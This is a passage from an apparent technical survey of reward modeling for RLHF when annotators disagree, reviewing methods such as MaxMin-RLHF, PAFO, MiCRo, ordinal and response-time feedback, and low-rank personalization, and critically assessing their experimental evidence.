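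The first experiment used simulated choices. Each answer was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility was always a. From 0.8 up, a hidden coin flip made its utility either 2a or 0, so the average was still a. An answer near 1 wins only about 55% of its comparisons, whereas one just below 0.8 wins about 90%. An ordinary reward model followed these win rates, as the Borda count theorem predicts, and ranked the answers with the highest average utility in the middle. The distributional models gave wide ranges to the answers above 0.8, correctly showing where the hidden variable mattered.

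To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the researchers calculate the share of variation in scores that the model's input explains:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²).

| Training labels | Normal version | Ten-score version |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| both, pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling gave the lowest r² in both versions. But r² was 0.53 for pooled labels in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other, so no fixed threshold identifies mixed objectives. Random mistakes also widen the ranges and are counted in r² as hidden context, so a low r² doesn't show that people persistently disagree. Disagreement between human annotators also seems harder to locate than a planted second objective, since Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model was only modestly better than chance at finding contested pairs.

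### Cautious scoring and its cost

A developer can use the ranges to avoid answers that might be very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the first percentile of their scores, which is μ − 2.33s in the normal version. Suppose a safe answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful but useful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the safe one ranks higher because its first percentile is −1.16, compared with −2.49 for the harmful one.

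| Model trained on pooled labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| normal version, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| normal version, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| ten-score version, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| ten-score version, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ranges alone didn't help. When answers were ranked by their mean scores, both distributional models chose the harmful answer somewhat more often than the ordinary model, though with 187 pairs these differences could be chance. Cautious ranking cut the rate to 13.4% in the ten-score version, clearly better than the ordinary model's 25.1% but still well above the 3.7% of the model trained on harmlessness alone. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to record which objective each annotator used.

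Cautious scoring can be harmful for minority judgments because it penalizes any answer that people disagree about. In the Pell Grant example, even a model that predicted each student's gain or loss exactly would give the answer that mentions the grant a first percentile of −1, the richer students' loss, compared with 0 for the answer that doesn't. Cautious scoring would therefore favor the answer without the grant, although mentioning it has the higher average utility.

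### One model per group

Developers can instead give each group its own reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this when the data records who made each choice but not that person's group. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each person to the model that gives that person's choices, taken together, the highest probability. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

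The second stage trains a single language model for everyone. At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, then updates the language model to raise that score. This follows the egalitarian principle of making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

But comparisons alone can't show which group is worst off, the same problem that Shirali and colleagues raised for individuals. The algorithm needs an outside convention that puts the groups' scores on a common scale.

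All the preferences in these experiments were simulated. In the larger ones, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different tastes, with 30 people per group for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds, the algorithm had put everyone in the right group. The researchers also varied the mix of the two groups and trained an ordinary pooled reward model on each mix. The last column below weights the two accuracies by group size:

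| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Accuracy for the minority fell 28 points between the first row and the last, to below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer whose test set had the same mix as the training data would have seen no decline.

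The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF fixes this is weaker. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of the original 7-billion-parameter model on 50 prompts. With a 10-to-1 mix, a model trained on the pooled reward won 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 45% judged by the minority's. The MaxMin model won 57.5% by the majority's preferences and 60% by the minority's. However, Chakraborty and colleagues give only one MaxMin result per dataset and describe its training data as evenly split between the groups. Compared with a pooled model also trained on an even split, the MaxMin model's average win rate was only 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points higher across three datasets, which could be chance with so few prompts.

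Their theoretical argument has a gap too. They claim that a pooled reward model's error for a group must be at least proportional to the group's average difference from all groups, weighted by group size. This holds for two groups, but with three, the differences can cancel. If three equally large groups choose answer A 50%, 90% and 10% of the time, the pooled rate is 50%, which is right for the first group even though that group differs from both others.

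### Sharing traits between groups

Separate models work poorly for small groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated one of the MaxMin experiments, in which the majority likes positive film reviews and the minority likes short ones. Results were worse for smaller minorities, and the minority needed a share of roughly 20% before the method served it about as well as the majority.

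This happens because each group's reward model learns only from that group's choices. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons from the group, so a group with 1% of the data has a bound about 4.5 times as wide as one with 20%. A smaller share could be enough in a much larger dataset, so the 20% threshold isn't a general rule.

SharedRep-RLHF assumes that the groups have some tastes in common. A frozen language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and a layer shared by all groups reduces the list to a few traits. Each group then has its own weights on those traits:

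score for group u = w₁ × trait₁ + w₂ × trait₂ + …, where the weights are at least 0 and sum to 1.

Everyone's choices help train the shared layer, while each group's own choices determine that group's weights. The film-review experiment used GPT-2, a language model that represents an answer with 768 numbers. A separate model for each group has to learn 768 weights from that group's choices alone. With two shared traits, those choices have to determine only one free number. The language model's training then favors the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

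Scoring formulas, not people, made the choices in the tests. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority gave 70% weight to positivity and 30% to brevity. For school math problems, both groups gave correctness 20% weight. The rest went to brevity for the majority and to detailed step-by-step explanations for the minority. The table shows the minority's average score for the language models' answers:

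| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Math, separate models | Math, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| true scores known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

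Sharing traits helped at every minority share for film reviews. For math problems, it helped at shares up to 10% and hurt at 15% and 20%. This roughly fits the earlier analysis of shrinkage, since borrowing from other groups should help most when a group has little data of its own. The math results are noisy, though. With separate models, the minority did worse at a 5% share than at 1%, despite having more data. MaxMin is designed to help the worst-off group, but at a 5% share it mostly served the majority. Its answers beat those of a model trained on the true scores 30% of the time by the majority's formula and only 5% of the time by the minority's.

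In a third test, the minority cared only about helpfulness and the majority mostly about harmlessness. With a 1% minority, sharing traits raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset and not on the group's own size. This can't be right for every group, because a group that contributed no comparisons would have the same bound as the others, yet nothing in the data would determine its weights. Sharing greatly reduces how much data the model needs from a small group, but it still needs some.

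### Rare tastes in personalized models

*PAFO* tests whether personalized reward models, which receive information about the individual user, serve people with unusual tastes as well as everyone else. It defines a user's support rate as the share of other users who would make the same choice, averaged over that user's comparisons. The 15% of users with the lowest support rates form the minority.

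All the users were simulated. In the first dataset, adapted from Personal-LLM, each of 100 users scored answers with a random weighting of ten existing reward models, though the settings made nearly every user follow just one. The 15 minority users therefore probably followed one or two unusual reward models. In the second dataset, DSP, each of 500 users preferred one of five styles. The minority consisted of the users who preferred three of these styles, such as literary answers, with 5% of all users preferring each.

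The table includes an ordinary pooled model and three personalized ones. VPL and GPO infer a user's taste from their past choices, while P-RLHF learns a separate list of numbers for each user. The last three rows build on P-RLHF.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
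| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

VPL and GPO did no better than the pooled model for the minority on Personal-LLM, and barely differed from it on DSP. Even P-RLHF had a gap between majority and minority of 19 points on Personal-LLM and 9 on DSP. A reward model that has information about who is choosing can still learn mostly the common tastes, because those account for most of the training loss.

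PAFO's remedy uses the model trained on everyone as the specialist for the majority, and the copies trained further on minority groups as the specialists for those groups. A final model then learns from all the comparisons. For each one, it is trained to match both the user's actual choice and the win probability predicted by the specialist for that user's group, a method called distillation. The group labels are needed only during training. Afterward, the model relies on the numbers learned for the user and a few answers the user liked before.

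PAFO's improvement over simpler methods is small. On Personal-LLM, the minority's 15 users supplied 300 test comparisons. PAFO got 225 right and the reweighted model got 220. The reweighting was also mild, counting minority comparisons at most 1.3 times as much as the rest. On DSP, PAFO has a clearer advantage, because reweighting lowered the majority's score by two points and PAFO didn't.

The specialists started from the same 4-billion-parameter language model as the others and reached 87% and 83% accuracy on minority tastes, so limited capacity alone can't explain the others' lower accuracy. The final model kept only 29% of the specialist's gain over P-RLHF on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP. Some loss is understandable, because a specialist can treat every user as a member of the minority, while the final model has to work out each user's taste and serve the majority as well.

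### Mixtures learned from anonymous choices

MiCRo needs neither group labels nor a record of who made each choice. Besides proving the bound on a single model's loss, Shen and colleagues built a system that trains several reward models together. A router, which is a small network that reads the prompt, decides how much each one should count. If the router gives model k the weight f_k(x) on prompt x, the loss for one comparison is

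loss = −log Σ f_k(x) × σ(r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected)), summed over the models k.

A second term in the loss pushes the weights toward equality, to stop one model from taking over every prompt.

The prompt matters because anonymous choices alone often aren't enough to separate a mixture of groups, for example when two equally large groups have exactly opposite tastes. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this problem by assigning all of a person's choices to the same group. MiCRo instead relies on some preferences being more common on certain prompts, so it can't separate two opposed groups that are equally common on every prompt.

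In the second stage, the router also receives context, such as an instruction describing what the user wants, and trains on a limited number of choices made in that context. The reward models stay fixed. For each choice, the algorithm multiplies every model's weight by e^(−loss/τ), where τ controls the size of the adjustment, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The router then learns to predict these new weights from the prompt and context.

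Suppose two models start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the user's choice. With τ = 1, the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A second choice with the same probabilities would change the weights to 0.90 and 0.10. The router can then apply what it has learned to new contexts without further choices.

Shen and colleagues created training data with a known hidden objective from datasets in which each answer is judged on several attributes. For every attribute, they treated the higher-rated answer as the chosen one, then mixed the comparisons without labeling which attribute had decided each one. They left out pairs on which all the attributes agreed. This produced 23,500 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. People rated the answers in HelpSteer2. Shen and colleagues call RPR human-labeled too, but Pitis and colleagues generated it with GPT-4 Turbo. Shen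 and colleagues also trained on a large collection of ordinary preference pairs.

The mixture outperformed the baselines on benchmarks that test several attributes. The full system, with its router trained on context, matched fully supervised methods and methods that adjust to a user's labeled examples at test time. These results concern different standards for judging an answer, such as helpfulness and coherence, rather than groups of people who disagree. Leaving out pairs on which every attribute agreed also made the hidden objective matter more often than it would in ordinary preference data, where a mixture would have fewer conflicts to learn from.

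## Whether richer feedback recovers lost distinctions

A mixture of reward models has to infer the hidden objective from choices alone. Developers can instead collect more information with each choice. Repeated questions, abstentions and best-of-three choices reveal some differences that forced choices hide. Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer an answer or explain why, and a website can record how long they took to choose. Most experiments with such feedback measured average accuracy, and many used robots or simulated people, so they give mostly indirect evidence about minority and conditional judgments.

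### Strength of preference

Asking how much better an answer is takes annotators little extra effort, because it only adds options to the same question. Using these ratings in training is harder. The Llama 2 loss requires a wider score gap for stronger preferences, another loss counts strong preferences up to three times as much as weak ones, and a third treats each preference level as the probability that the preferred answer wins. Developers set these gaps, weights and probabilities by hand.

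Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the numbers from the data. If s is the score gap in favor of the first answer, their model assumes

P(label is k or higher) = σ(s − ζ_k),

where ζ_k is a learned threshold for level k. If the threshold for "significantly better" is 3, a gap of 1 gives that label 12% of the time and a gap of 3 gives it half the time. The loss is −log of the probability of the recorded label, plus a penalty that stops the thresholds from growing without limit.

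The researchers trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose labels run from −3 to +3. On 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. When they instead trained models with the older losses and fitted thresholds afterward, the highest exact-match rate was 16%, and that model came within one level 49% of the time.

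Gains in ranking answers were less consistent. The best ordinal version beat all three older losses in only 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, starting model and benchmark. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, it averaged 39% accuracy, which is worse than guessing and about the same as the loss that weights comparisons by strength.

The ordinal model's results look more impressive against plain Bradley-Terry training. On another benchmark, it made 282 errors instead of 433, and the average score gap in those errors was 0.50 instead of 3.83. But the smaller gaps may partly reflect a different scale, because the penalty on the thresholds tends to keep the ordinal model's scores small, while eight passes over the data allow plain training to keep widening its gaps.

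Strength labels could help a minority that cares more than the majority, but a short scale limits how much. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the richer 80% of students label the answer without the grant slightly better, and the poorer 20% label the answer with the grant significantly better. If a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one, the grant answer's share of the weighted comparisons rises from 20% to 43%, still too little to rank it first. With that weighting, a minority would need to make more than 25% of the comparisons for its answer to rank first, however much its members gain.

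The ordinal model also treats all evenly split pairs alike. If half the annotators significantly prefer one answer and half significantly prefer the other, the best-fitting gap is 0, the same as when everyone reports a tie. The labels differ between these cases, but the model can't represent the difference with one gap per pair and a shared set of thresholds. A model that also predicts a variance for each answer, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained, can use some of this information.

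### Margins from several judgments

Several choices on the same pair can show how strongly a group favors one answer. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, turn n choices into a margin,

m = |votes for the first answer − n/2| / (n/2),

and use it in the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m). A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, an eight-to-two vote gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. Ten human choices at $1.30 each would cost $13 per pair, so the researchers instead had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judge each pair ten times, with some randomness.

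To test the resulting reward model, three annotators looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The table shows how well the model's predictions correlated with those estimates:

| Type of pair | Pairs | Without margins | With margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| one correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| several correct answers | 106 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| several correct answers, unfamiliar datasets | 34 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

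Margins helped where people could reasonably disagree, but there were so few pairs that the improvement could be chance. Predicting that 60% of people prefer an answer is more accurate than treating it as a clear winner, but the model still ranks that answer first for the 40% who don't.

The margin doesn't depend on which answer most of the simulated judges preferred. If the human annotator chose an answer that only two of the ten judges preferred, the margin is still 0.6, so training pushes harder toward that choice than it would on an evenly split pair. This could reinforce either a genuine minority judgment or a mistake. Ten samples from one language model also don't represent ten people, and Padmakumar and colleagues warn that synthetic labels may misrepresent groups of users.

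### Response time

Response times require no extra work from annotators. People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are close. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the score gap r, with random fluctuations along the way. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a limit on either side. With the limit set to 1,

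P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)) and average time = tanh(r) / r.

The first formula is Bradley-Terry with the gap doubled. If choosing the first answer counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1, the gap equals the average choice divided by the average time. The last column of the table shows how many choices without times are as informative as one choice with its time, based on the paper's variance formulas for one pair that people compare many times.

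| Score gap | Better answer wins | Average time | Choices without times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

Response times add little when two answers are close, but a great deal when one is strongly preferred. In those pairs, nearly everyone chooses the same answer, but the response time keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows. For scores that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of ordinary training grows exponentially with the size of the scores, while the error of their method grows only polynomially.

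The method needs an estimate t of the average time for each pair, and errors in t could distort the scores. If Y is the choice and T the recorded time, the simplest loss is (Y − r × t)². When t is 10% too high, this makes every gap about 9% too small. Sawarni and colleagues instead use

loss = (Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²,

where r₀ is a first estimate of the gap from choices alone. If r₀ is correct, the error in t cancels. If r₀ is 10% too low, the final gap is only about 1% too small.

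The theory assumes that everyone shares the same scores, so it doesn't solve the problem of a minority with strong preferences. The average decision time is always positive, so after dividing by it, the estimate still favors the majority's answer. In the Pell Grant example, if students' gains and losses set the speed of their decisions, the estimated gap is −0.66 for the answer that mentions the grant, although its true average benefit is +3.2. Recording who made each choice would help, because a few timed choices from one poorer student would suggest a very strong preference.

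The researchers simulated all the choices and times in the experiments with the same psychological model that the method assumes. In the most realistic test, an existing model scored images from a dataset of about 500,000, and the researchers simulated choices and times from those scores. Their loss gave more accurate scores than ordinary training. Real annotators also have to read the answers, and comparing a 356-word answer with a 53-word one takes time even when the choice is easy. Sawarni and colleagues prove that small errors in estimating this reading time have little effect, but they didn't test the method on people reading text.

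### Comparing features one by one

A choice between two answers rarely shows which difference between them mattered. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks people to compare individual features as well as whole options. Its example is foraging for mushrooms that vary in six features, such as color, smell and weight. The training loss counts choices between mushrooms and choices between features equally.

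People also describe which features mattered, and the method assumes that the others didn't. It creates new comparisons by swapping those other features between the two mushrooms and keeping the recorded choice. If only one of six features mattered and the mushrooms differed in all six, one human choice could yield 31 more comparisons.

In simulations, the full method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary training to identify the best mushroom, especially when only one feature mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task where real people wrote the descriptions and GPT-4 converted them into lists of relevant features.

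Thirty-six people then tried the mushroom task, with 12 assigned to each kind of question. Their answers produced results similar to those of the simulations. Compared with people who only chose between mushrooms, those who also compared every feature took significantly longer and reported more frustration. The group that did both and also wrote descriptions showed neither effect. This group had the most to do, so the lack of a difference may reflect variation between small groups. Participants followed scoring rules that the researchers gave them, so the study shows that people can communicate assigned preferences but doesn't test whether they can accurately explain their own.

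Swapping features too broadly could erase a conditional judgment. Suppose someone prefers a brief answer to an urgent prompt and gives brevity as the reason. A method that treated every other feature as irrelevant would extend this preference to ordinary prompts. Peng and colleagues swap only values that differ between the two options, so the prompt's urgency, which both answers share, stays fixed. But their reward is a plain sum of features, so it would still need an interaction term between urgency and brevity to learn that the preference depends on urgency.

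### Separating causes from coincidences

A stated reason can also stop a model from learning a misleading shortcut. If the larger of two cubes is always red in the training data, a reward model may learn to favor red. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) attaches short explanations, such as "the cube is larger", to choices between robot movements.

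A frozen language model turns the explanation into a direction in the reward model's internal representation. The method splits each movement's score into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder. One loss term requires the first part to account for the choice. Another penalizes the squared difference between the two movements' remainders, which discourages the model from using color to account for the choice. A third keeps the first part from becoming the whole score.

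The researchers tested this on simulated robots by swapping the colors after training. The last two columns are averages over four tasks:

| Training | Picking up, two tasks | Placing, two tasks | Four tasks | Four tasks, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no reasons | 60% | 82% | 86% | 71% |
| reasons as an extra score | 62% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| reasons that split the score | 82% | 94% | 88% | 99% |

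Reasons helped most when the model worked from images, where color is easy to notice. In the other four-task test, they helped little on average and lowered accuracy on one task. The tasks paired size with different colors, so the comparisons themselves gave some evidence against using color.

These results are relevant to language models that mistake length for quality, but the experiments didn't include any. They also used automatically generated reasons that correctly identified what had driven each choice. The trained model receives no reasons when it scores something new, so it still has to combine everything into a single score. Reasons can clarify what each person valued, but they don't settle how to treat people who value different things.

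### Written critiques

Some reward models write a critique of both answers before naming a winner. Training usually rewards them only for naming the right winner, which they can do half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such critiques with those that human annotators had written for HelpSteer3. When the models named the right winner, their critiques still didn't match the human ones 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Some of the mismatched critiques may have made valid points that the annotators hadn't mentioned.

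Wang and colleagues give the model a reward of 0 for picking the wrong winner, 1 for picking the right one, and a bonus if its critique also makes main points similar to those in the human critique. GPT-5 mini extracts and compares the points. Its judgments of the critiques were correct 86% of the time on 49 examples the researchers labeled by hand.

Writing a critique takes more effort than making a choice, and few datasets include critiques. The team therefore trained a second model to predict the bonus and used it on comparisons without human critiques, updating it as training continued. Giving the bonus only where critiques existed worked worse than using no critiques, probably because the two kinds of data followed different reward rules.

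With 164,000 training comparisons, the critique bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The effect on RLHF was larger. AI judges preferred answers from a language model trained with the critique-based reward model 52% of the time and answers from the comparison model 39% of the time; the rest were ties. The preferred answers were shorter, so a bias toward length doesn't explain the result.

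These gains are in average quality on real language tasks, and the method may do little for people with minority preferences. HelpSteer3 already excludes the judgments that agreed least, and the reward is 0 whenever the model disagrees with the recorded winner. A critique that accurately explained why some people prefer the other answer would therefore receive no reward.

### Asking better questions

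In the urgent-prompt example, someone who makes 19 comparisons sees about one urgent prompt on average. Choosing the questions deliberately could help more than asking many more at random. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study this with a robot arm that learns to carry a mug of coffee. People first demonstrate the task, but they often neglect something, such as the distance to a laptop.

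The method sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant, then builds an "informed prior", a starting belief about how much each feature matters. The prior keeps what the robot learned about well-taught features, makes no assumption about poorly taught ones and pulls irrelevant ones toward zero. Ordinary regularization shrinks any effect with little data behind it, whereas this prior leaves poorly taught features free to change. The robot then asks people to compare two movements, choosing the comparison that should reduce its uncertainty most. The two movements tend to differ in the features it still has to learn.

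In simulations, the informed prior beat standard question selection by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, averaged over 20 settings. Merker and colleagues then ran a study in which 12 people answered questions with and without the prior, and with and without an explanation that named the feature the robot was unsure about. They tested six hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Supported? | p-value |
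|---|---|---|
| the prior improves what the robot learns | yes | below 0.001 |
| explanations improve what the robot learns | yes | below 0.001 |
| explanations make the questions easier | yes | 0.002 |
| explanations make the questions' purpose clearer | yes | 0.026 |
| explanations help people express what the robot needs to learn | no | 0.113 |
| people prefer to have explanations | no | 0.231 |

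The prior and the explanations worked better together than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also lowered the workload participants reported from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants ranked the versions with explanations higher on average, but with 12 people the difference could be due to chance.

Explanations can eventually hurt performance. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, it peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers about only the distance to the laptop don't show how to weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the goals without help.

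The study's task was easier than the one a developer would face, because the researchers gave the system the correct list of poorly taught features and told participants which four goals to follow. In the simulations, GPT-5.2 labeled features as irrelevant based on whether a typical person would consider them necessary. A feature that matters only to a minority could therefore be labeled irrelevant, and the prior would then pull its weight toward zero before anyone answered a question.

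### Comparing feedback at equal budgets

A fair comparison would give every kind of feedback the same amount of annotators' time. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated 10,000 examples of each of six kinds: ratings, pairwise choices, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They then trained agents on ten control tasks, such as walking and driving.

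Other kinds of feedback matched or beat pairwise choices across the tasks. The two kinds based on groups of situations generally did best, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Averaging the reward models from all six kinds matched the best single kind on one running task but did no better than the average single kind on a walking task.

The comparison used equal numbers of examples, but some kinds take more effort to produce than others. A pairwise choice takes one click after watching two short clips, while a demonstration requires someone to perform the task. Each simulated description supplied the exact average reward for a group of situations, which no human annotator could provide. The experiment therefore shows that pairwise choices aren't always the most informative kind of feedback, but it doesn't show which kind gives the most information per hour or dollar.

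Hwang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of reasons with extra choices. Doubling the number of choices per task from 1,000 to 2,000 barely helped the models without reasons. Adding reasons raised accuracy on the picking task from 60% to 82%, and accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the choices had reasons. In that setting, a few hundred reasons appear to have helped more than a thousand extra choices, because more choices with the same coincidence couldn't show whether size or color mattered. The advantage would probably be smaller in data without such a perfect coincidence.

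### New sources of noise and bias

Richer feedback gives annotators more ways to be inconsistent. People who rated nearly identical exchanges in PRISM sometimes gave very different scores, and people in Wu's experiment defended answers they had rejected. A method that treats every stated reason as the true cause of a choice could learn a plausible explanation invented afterward. Hwang and colleagues did not test their method on reasons from real people.

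People also differ in how they use a scale. Afsharrad and colleagues learn one set of thresholds for everyone, so a person who calls every preference significant appears to care more than someone who uses more cautious labels. Similarly, in Sawarni and colleagues' response-time model, someone who requires twice as much evidence before choosing appears to care half as much.

Random errors seem manageable. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every strength label by one level, average benchmark accuracy stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% with the original labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones did no harm, and the model still learned something useful when they replaced half. In Metz and colleagues' simulations, descriptions held up better under noise than ratings or pairwise choices.

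Errors that differ between groups would be harder to correct. If members of a minority tend to express strong preferences in mild terms, a model that uses the same thresholds for everyone will underestimate how much they care. More labels of the same kind will only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong estimate. Correcting it would require knowing who gave each label and having other evidence of what those people want.

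## Whether shared structure lets a model learn individuals from few comparisons

Even with richer feedback, one person can rarely supply enough of it to train a reward model from scratch. Developers can get around this with a structured prior, an assumption built into the model about how people's preferences are related. The usual assumption is that people differ in only a few ways. SharedRep-RLHF applied this idea to groups, and several methods apply it to individuals by writing person u's score for answer y to prompt x as

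r_u(x, y) = w_u1 × φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK × φ_K(x, y).

Each base function φ gives an answer a score, perhaps for detail or warmth, though the model learns these functions in training without anyone naming them. The functions are the same for everyone, and only the K weights differ from person to person. Suppose one answer scores 2 higher than another on detail and 1 lower on warmth. Someone with weights of 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth would score it 1.5 higher overall, while someone with weights of −1 and 0.5 would score it 2.5 lower.

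A newcomer's comparisons then have to determine only K numbers. The earlier shrinkage calculation assumed that the noise in one comparison has 20 times the variance of people's real differences (t = 0.05). If those differences are spread evenly over K directions, n comparisons reveal roughly a share nt / (nt + K) of how a person departs from the average:

| Comparisons | 1 direction | 6 directions | 4,096 directions |
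|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 49% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 67 | 77% | 36% | 0.08% |
| 200 | 91% | 63% | 0.2% |

The last column corresponds to fitting a separate weight for each of the 4,096 numbers with which a typical 8-billion-parameter model represents an answer.

### Do values have to be low-dimensional?

A forced choice has two outcomes, so ten choices can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of people. If people's values varied independently in thousands of ways, no method could learn one person's values from a few choices. This suggests that AI systems can learn people's values from limited feedback only if those values are low-dimensional, meaning that a short list of numbers describes how one person differs from another.

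One objection to relying on shared structure is that a single direction can depend on a complex concept. "Don't manipulate me" might need only one weight, but a model has to understand a great deal about persuasion to recognize manipulation. The number of weights measures how many ways people differ, not how complex the concepts they care about are. If a language model has already learned a concept from text, a few comparisons may be enough to find someone's weight on it, but having few weights to find won't help if the model hasn't learned the concept.

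I think the counting argument survives in a weaker form: people's differences have to be few relative to the concepts the model already has.

 

A model with shared structure can miss unusual tastes. If it has six base functions and 1% of people care about something unrelated to all of them, a seventh function for those people would barely reduce the training loss, so the model is unlikely to learn one. No weighting of the six functions can then express what those people want.

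### Learning the directions

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model that represents each answer with 4,096 numbers. It learns to combine these numbers into K base scores and gives each person one weight per score. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. For a new person, LoRe keeps the way it computes the base scores fixed and fits only the weights.

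In a test with simulated users, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of new users' choices after nine comparisons from each, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model. On PRISM, with fewer than four comparisons per person, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5%. Later studies couldn't reproduce the PRISM result.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but allows negative weights. Its method, PReF, arranges the recorded choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. A standard matrix technique finds the few patterns that explain most of the table. Training starts from these patterns and refines them, with a penalty on large weights. Results varied more between runs when either this starting point or the penalty was removed.

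PReF also chooses which questions to ask a newcomer. Let d be the list of differences between two answers' base scores, and p the predicted probability that the person picks the first answer. After each choice, the method updates

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ, summed over the questions asked so far,

where β is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. It then looks for a pair with the largest dᵀH⁻¹d. H records how much the earlier questions revealed about each combination of weights, so the method favors pairs that differ in ways it hasn't yet tested. After several questions about detail, for example, it would tend to ask about warmth. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With 40 comparisons per person, using more than six base functions brought little improvement.

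PReF needs many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants rarely did. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore added choices simulated by language models, about 50 per prompt, so their strong results on this version of PRISM provide little evidence about its human participants.

They also ran a trial with 28 volunteers, using base functions learned from simulated users. Each volunteer made 15 choices, from which the system learned their weights, and then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalized one. The personalized answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. But the trial didn't test answers tuned to the volunteers' average taste or to a different volunteer's taste. If most volunteers liked more detail than GPT-4o usually gives, one shared adjustment could have produced the same result.

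### More people or more comparisons from each

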